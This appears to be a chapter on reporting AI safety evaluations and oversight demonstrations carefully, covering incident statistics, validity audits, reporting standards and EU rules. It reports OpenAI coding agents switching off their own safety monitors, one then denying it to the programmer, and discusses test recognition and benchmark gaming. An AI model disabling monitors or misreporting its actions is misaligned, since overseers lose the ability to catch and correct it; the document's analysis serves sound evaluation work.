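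Later that month, OpenAI described two agents that had weakened their own monitoring during internal coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent, which had been told not to send messages on the staff chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, and told the programmer that it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the denial. OpenAI said it had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off, and had no satisfying explanation yet.

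These cases prove that such behavior happens, but they don't show how often. If the 19 cases came from 19,000 runs, the rate would be one in 1,000. If they came from 1.9 billion, it would be one in 100 million. Even a count of runs would not be enough, because the number of published cases depends on several things at once:

published cases = runs × rate of misbehavior × chance of discovery × chance of publication

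The list gives only the left side, so a longer list next year could mean that agents got worse, or that OpenAI ran more of them, watched them more closely or published more of what it found.

The number of known cases depends partly on how likely OpenAI is to discover them. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI found many of them only months later. A drop in cases since June therefore doesn't show that the agents have improved, because some recent cases may still be undiscovered. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, which should reveal more cases even if the agents behave no worse. It also describes six cases from September as the first under a new disclosure framework.

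An agent that turns off its monitor lowers the chance that anyone notices what it does next. Suppose 100 runs out of a million contain an unsafe act, and monitoring normally catches 90% of them. If the agent switches off the monitor in half of those runs and nobody notices, monitoring catches only 45. The agent then appears to misbehave half as often as one that commits just as many unsafe acts but leaves the monitor on.

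The maker could avoid much of this problem by having engineers fully audit randomly chosen runs, using records that the agent can't alter. If they audited 1,000 server runs and found two with unsafe acts, the estimated rate would be 0.2%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.02% to 0.7%. The incident reports are still useful for deciding what to test beforehand. After reading about the staff chat app, the maker could give its agent a ticket with the same instruction and see whether the alerts stay on.

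## Reporting a demonstration without claiming too much

Suppose the maker of the coding agent announces, "Our scheme keeps agents safe." The 200 tickets were real and the maker counted honestly, but readers who see only that sentence could reasonably think the claim covers the servers. The maker could prevent this by stating the conditions behind the result. Researchers in several fields have written rules about which conditions a report should state.

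### An audit of 19 studies

Influential experiments on AI risk share the tickets' main weakness, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). The paper audits 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behavior. The properties are agency, autonomous replication (a model copying itself to other computers and running there), goal misgeneralization (pursuing a goal that fitted the training tasks but not later ones), persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in) and strategic deception.

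Some studies tested more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of a study and a property. Three of the researchers independently scored each pair on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote:

- Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. A test of deception has little of it if a model could get the same score just by following instructions.
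- Content validity is the degree to which a test covers all the important parts of the property. A test of replication that gives the model separate subtasks, and never the whole job, leaves out a central part.
- External validity, as before, concerns whether the finding carries over to other settings.

The table counts the scores for the 25 pairs.

| | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
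|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

No study reached the top score for external validity. A study could earn it by testing several model families under realistic conditions, varying the prompts, and checking whether the models recognized that they were being tested and whether this affected the results.

Nearly every pair got the same middle score for external validity, so the audit can't show which studies come closest to real use. The raters sometimes disagreed, and in at least one case they gave three different scores. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favors striking results. Still, these are the studies people cite in policy arguments, so their shared weakness matters.

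Uuk and colleagues then used the scores to rate the evidence for each of the eight properties: "weakly plausible" for six, "speculative" for autonomous replication, and "weakly implausible" for situational awareness. Stricter scoring would have reduced five of the six to "speculative", while more generous scoring would have raised agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible". The rating for situational awareness looks out of date, because the studies tested models available up to mid-2025. Since then, *EvalDetectBench* has found that a range of models can tell tests from real use much better than chance.

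These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. An experiment too artificial to show that a model would deceive people in real use can't show that it wouldn't, either. Uuk and colleagues therefore treat weak evidence as a reason to look for better evidence, for example through independent assessments and incident reports, rather than to dismiss the risk.

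Responsible researchers may never be able to achieve high external validity when they test for the most dangerous properties. For example, the most direct test of whether a model can spread to other people's computers is to let it try. A regulator that required such evidence before acting might get it only from a real disaster.

The audit covers evidence of danger, but the three kinds of validity also apply to evidence of safety. The maker's count of zero unsafe acts raises a problem of construct validity, because it depends on the engineer's ability to notice such acts as well as on the agent's conduct. The maker looked for deleted data, disabled logs and misused passwords, but an agent can also do harm by leaking data, which is a problem of content validity. The servers raise the problem of external validity.

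### What reporting standards ask for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A developer should report the exact version of the model, the number of questions, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, and the number of runs with a measure of uncertainty. It should also state what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it wrote this down before the test. The criteria apply only to the report, so a developer could meet all of them with a bad test, though readers would then have a better chance of noticing that it was bad.

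*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the standard with three spring 2025 reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one developer, and another eight were partly met at best. No developer met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how they drew out the model's performance, and stating what would have proved the conclusion wrong.

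All three developers published before the STREAM standard existed, so the comparison shows what they did without it, not whether they ignored it. Reed and colleagues, who also helped write STREAM, chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so typical reports were probably worse. Newer ones may be better.

One of their examples shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a format in which the model had to pick one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% on it while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had said which format it used, but did not mention that this format might be too easy to separate the two models.

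Tests of agents have further problems, because a program has to judge the outcome of a long series of actions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for such tests and applies it to ten popular ones. In seven, an agent could pass a task without the ability it was meant to measure, or fail despite having that ability. In seven, the scoring did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. All ten had shortcomings in their reporting of results.

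In one of the ten, τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the right response is to refuse. An agent that returned empty answers passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Safety demonstrations are especially prone to this flaw, since an agent that does nothing commits no unsafe acts. A report that an agent committed no unsafe acts should therefore also state how much of the work it completed.

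Other errors in the same test made agents look worse than they were. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read the step-by-step logs of 13 models and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. On average, the models passed 20.8% of all the tasks in all five attempts, and 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded. These figures imply that the models passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts.

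The logs also showed differences in safety that did not appear in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules about four times as often as Gemini, a rough ratio based on 13 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs by default, with restricted access where privacy or trade secrets require it. They also want anyone who searches the logs with a language model to check a sample of its labels against human judgment. In a search for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, avoiding misses matters more than avoiding false alarms, which are easy to check by hand.

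### Saying where a result should hold

In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every empirical paper identify the populations its findings should apply to and justify the choice. They argue that without such a statement, readers assume the findings generalize as broadly as possible.

According to *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency*, the statement should list the conditions researchers think the result needs, the conditions they think make no difference, and the "known unknowns", which are factors that might matter but that they did not vary. For the 2018 digit game, a necessary condition might be that debaters cannot misreport a pixel. The choice between four and six pixels seems to make little difference to the main finding. The effect of using a human judge is a known unknown. If researchers list the conditions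 they think make no difference, anyone can change one, see whether the result holds, and correct them if it doesn't.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has a similar rule for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system. Researchers should state the people, task, workplace and AI version to which the results apply, and what further evidence would support applying them more widely. The paper also recommends stronger statistical evidence for new causal claims, with a *p*-value threshold of 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05. These rules would suit an experiment that randomly assigned engineers to review code with or without an AI critic, a kind of trial that STREAM doesn't cover.

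### The European rules

The legally binding rules come from the European Union. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to show how companies could comply. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

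Companies do not have to sign the Code, and those that don't can meet their duties in other ways. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies have signed. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order companies to reduce a risk, withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It still prefers to begin with technical discussions.

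The Code addresses several ways a test can mislead. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires companies running full evaluations to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what a model can do, minimize the chance that the model deceives its testers, and match the test to the model's expected use. METR's (2025) template for company safety policies, based partly on the Code, adds scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help testers meet such standards.

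Few developers come under these rules. The chairs who led the drafting say they assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, in a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. The rules do not apply to most researchers who publish toy demonstrations, or to the maker of the coding agent unless it also provides one of the most advanced models. Even companies that sign may run checks during development that do not meet the full requirements.

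Outsiders also have difficulty judging whether companies comply. Signatories report to the Commission's AI Office, and EU law protects the confidential information they send. Public evidence comes mostly from what companies choose to disclose. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison based partly on a survey of companies, one developer let outside testers publish their findings only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them. The Chinese developer Z.ai named a government ministry's academy as its outside tester.

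### Seven disclosures

Most of these standards were written for tests of what a model can do, or of what people can do with its help. A demonstration of an oversight scheme can fail in other ways too. The table lists seven things researchers should disclose about such a demonstration, and what readers may wrongly assume if researchers omit them.

| Disclosure | What readers may otherwise assume |
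|---|---|
| Difficulty and length of the tasks | The result holds for harder and longer work |
| Capability gap between producer and overseer | The overseer could check a more able producer equally well |
| Type of producer, benign or adversarial | The catch rate for accidents also applies to deliberate faults |
| Number of attempts, including failed ones | The scheme worked the first time |
| Signs that the producer recognized the test | It would behave the same way in real use |
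| Number of trials, with an upper bound on the failure rate | No failures means no risk |
| Deployments that the claim does not cover | The claim covers all of them |

STREAM's criteria already include the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, but not the capability gap, the type of producer, or how many versions of a method the developer tried before the one it reports.

Most of the disclosures take only a sentence, but some require extra measurements. Researchers can describe the tasks' difficulty by reporting how often other agents fail them. To measure the capability gap between the overseer and the producer, they can have each do the same tasks alone and report both scores. For test recognition, they can report how the agent behaved when they told it about the test.

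### Rewriting the maker's claim

For the 200 tickets, the rule of three gave an upper bound of 1.5% on the chance of an unsafe act per ticket. But suppose the maker tried ten versions of the agent on the same tickets and reported the one with the clean record. If each version has a 1.5% rate and they fail independently, the chance that at least one gets a clean record is about 39%, compared with 5% for a single version.

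To keep the overall chance of error at 5%, the maker can allow each version only a 0.5% chance of passing by luck. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ equal to 0.005 gives a limit of 2.6%. If the tickets came from eight codebases and count as about 59 independent ones, as calculated earlier, the limit rises to about 9%. This limit covers only the unsafe acts that the engineer would notice. If the engineer notices half of them, the limit for all unsafe acts is about 17%.

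With these corrections, "our scheme keeps agents safe" becomes:

> One fixed version of our coding agent completed 200 tickets of about 20 steps each, drawn from eight codebases. An engineer read every change before it took effect and found no deleted data, disabled logs or misused passwords. The engineer could probably judge these fixes at least as well as the agent could write them. We had tried ten versions of the agent on these tickets and report the one with the best record. We are 95% confident that this version commits unsafe acts of these kinds that the engineer would notice on at most about 9% of similar tickets. We did not plant faults to test the review, use an agent that was trying to deceive the engineer, or check whether the agent recognized that it was being tested. The result does not cover live servers, longer or unreviewed work, tasks with no honest solution, or other versions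 of the agent.

The new version does not include the claim that the scheme works, since the engineer found nothing to stop. The maker could add to it with little extra work. Running the chosen version on 200 new tickets without a failure would remove the penalty for the ten attempts. If the engineer also reviewed 50 changes with planted faults and caught them all, the maker could add that the engineer misses at most about 6% of such faults.

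A bounded claim is most useful when it also limits what people do. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case", a document that links one specific claim to its evidence, the uses that the evidence permits, and what happens if the evidence fails. In the paper's example, a system detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs. Good results on photographs support using it for detection, but a clinic would need further evidence before letting it guide treatment.

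Mukundan and colleagues write mainly about systems that judge people, such as job applicants, but the maker could use the same format. The 200 tickets would be enough to permit further work on similar tickets under full review, but work on the servers would need a separate case. If an audit found an unsafe act that the engineer had missed, the maker would have to narrow the permitted use or collect more evidence.

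### Costs and objections

Disclosure takes time that developers may not have. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often write their reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams testing at once. They argue that a common template saves some of this time because developers don't have to decide from scratch what to include. Reading logs is also expensive when one run produces millions of words. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely usually reveals more than spending the same money on extra runs.

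Some details are dangerous to publish. A table of the faults an engineer usually misses would help an attacker, and perhaps a later agent trained on the report. STREAM recommends leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and printing that body's statement about them.

Researchers can also complete a checklist without letting it change their claims. The systematic review *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found that in more than 52% of articles, researchers made generalized claims despite having reported limits on how far their results applied. Most of these articles used generics, sentences such as "the drug reduces pain" that don't say for whom or how often. "Our scheme keeps agents safe" is also a generic. Listing limitations on the last page does little good if the summary leaves them out,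 so the main limits belong in the sentence that states the result.

More careful wording does not guarantee better evidence. *Diversity, Openness, and Generality in Practice* examined 728 articles published in *Psychological Science* between 2019 and 2024. Authors became more restrained in their conclusions and justified their sample sizes more often, but made little progress in studying people from more varied places and backgrounds. The restraint still helps, because readers can give less weight to results from a narrow sample if they know about it. AI researchers could similarly learn to write "we tested only short tasks" without going on to test long ones.

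Too much caution can also mislead, because a busy official could read "speculative" as "nothing to worry about". Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that under their rules, a study that finds dangerous behavior in a somewhat artificial setting can get the same "speculative" label as a study that finds none, so they advise readers to look at the direction of the evidence as well as the label. They also want regulators to expect less mature evidence for loss of control than for risks with simpler causes. That seems right for deciding what to investigate, since investigating takes little effort compared with the possible harm. It would be a poor rule for deciding what to believe, because claims that are harder to test would then need less evidence.

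Cautious reporting can also hide progress. In 2017, a report on learning from human preferences that discussed only the tasks tested would have covered simulated robots and Atari games, and its readers might have overlooked the importance of a method later used to train ChatGPT. Researchers can avoid this by making predictions and labeling them as such. STREAM's criteria cover both forecasts of near-term performance and the results that would prove a conclusion wrong. The maker could write that it expects the engineer to catch at least 90% of planted faults in 200-step jobs, and that it will drop the plan for the servers if the figure is below 80%.
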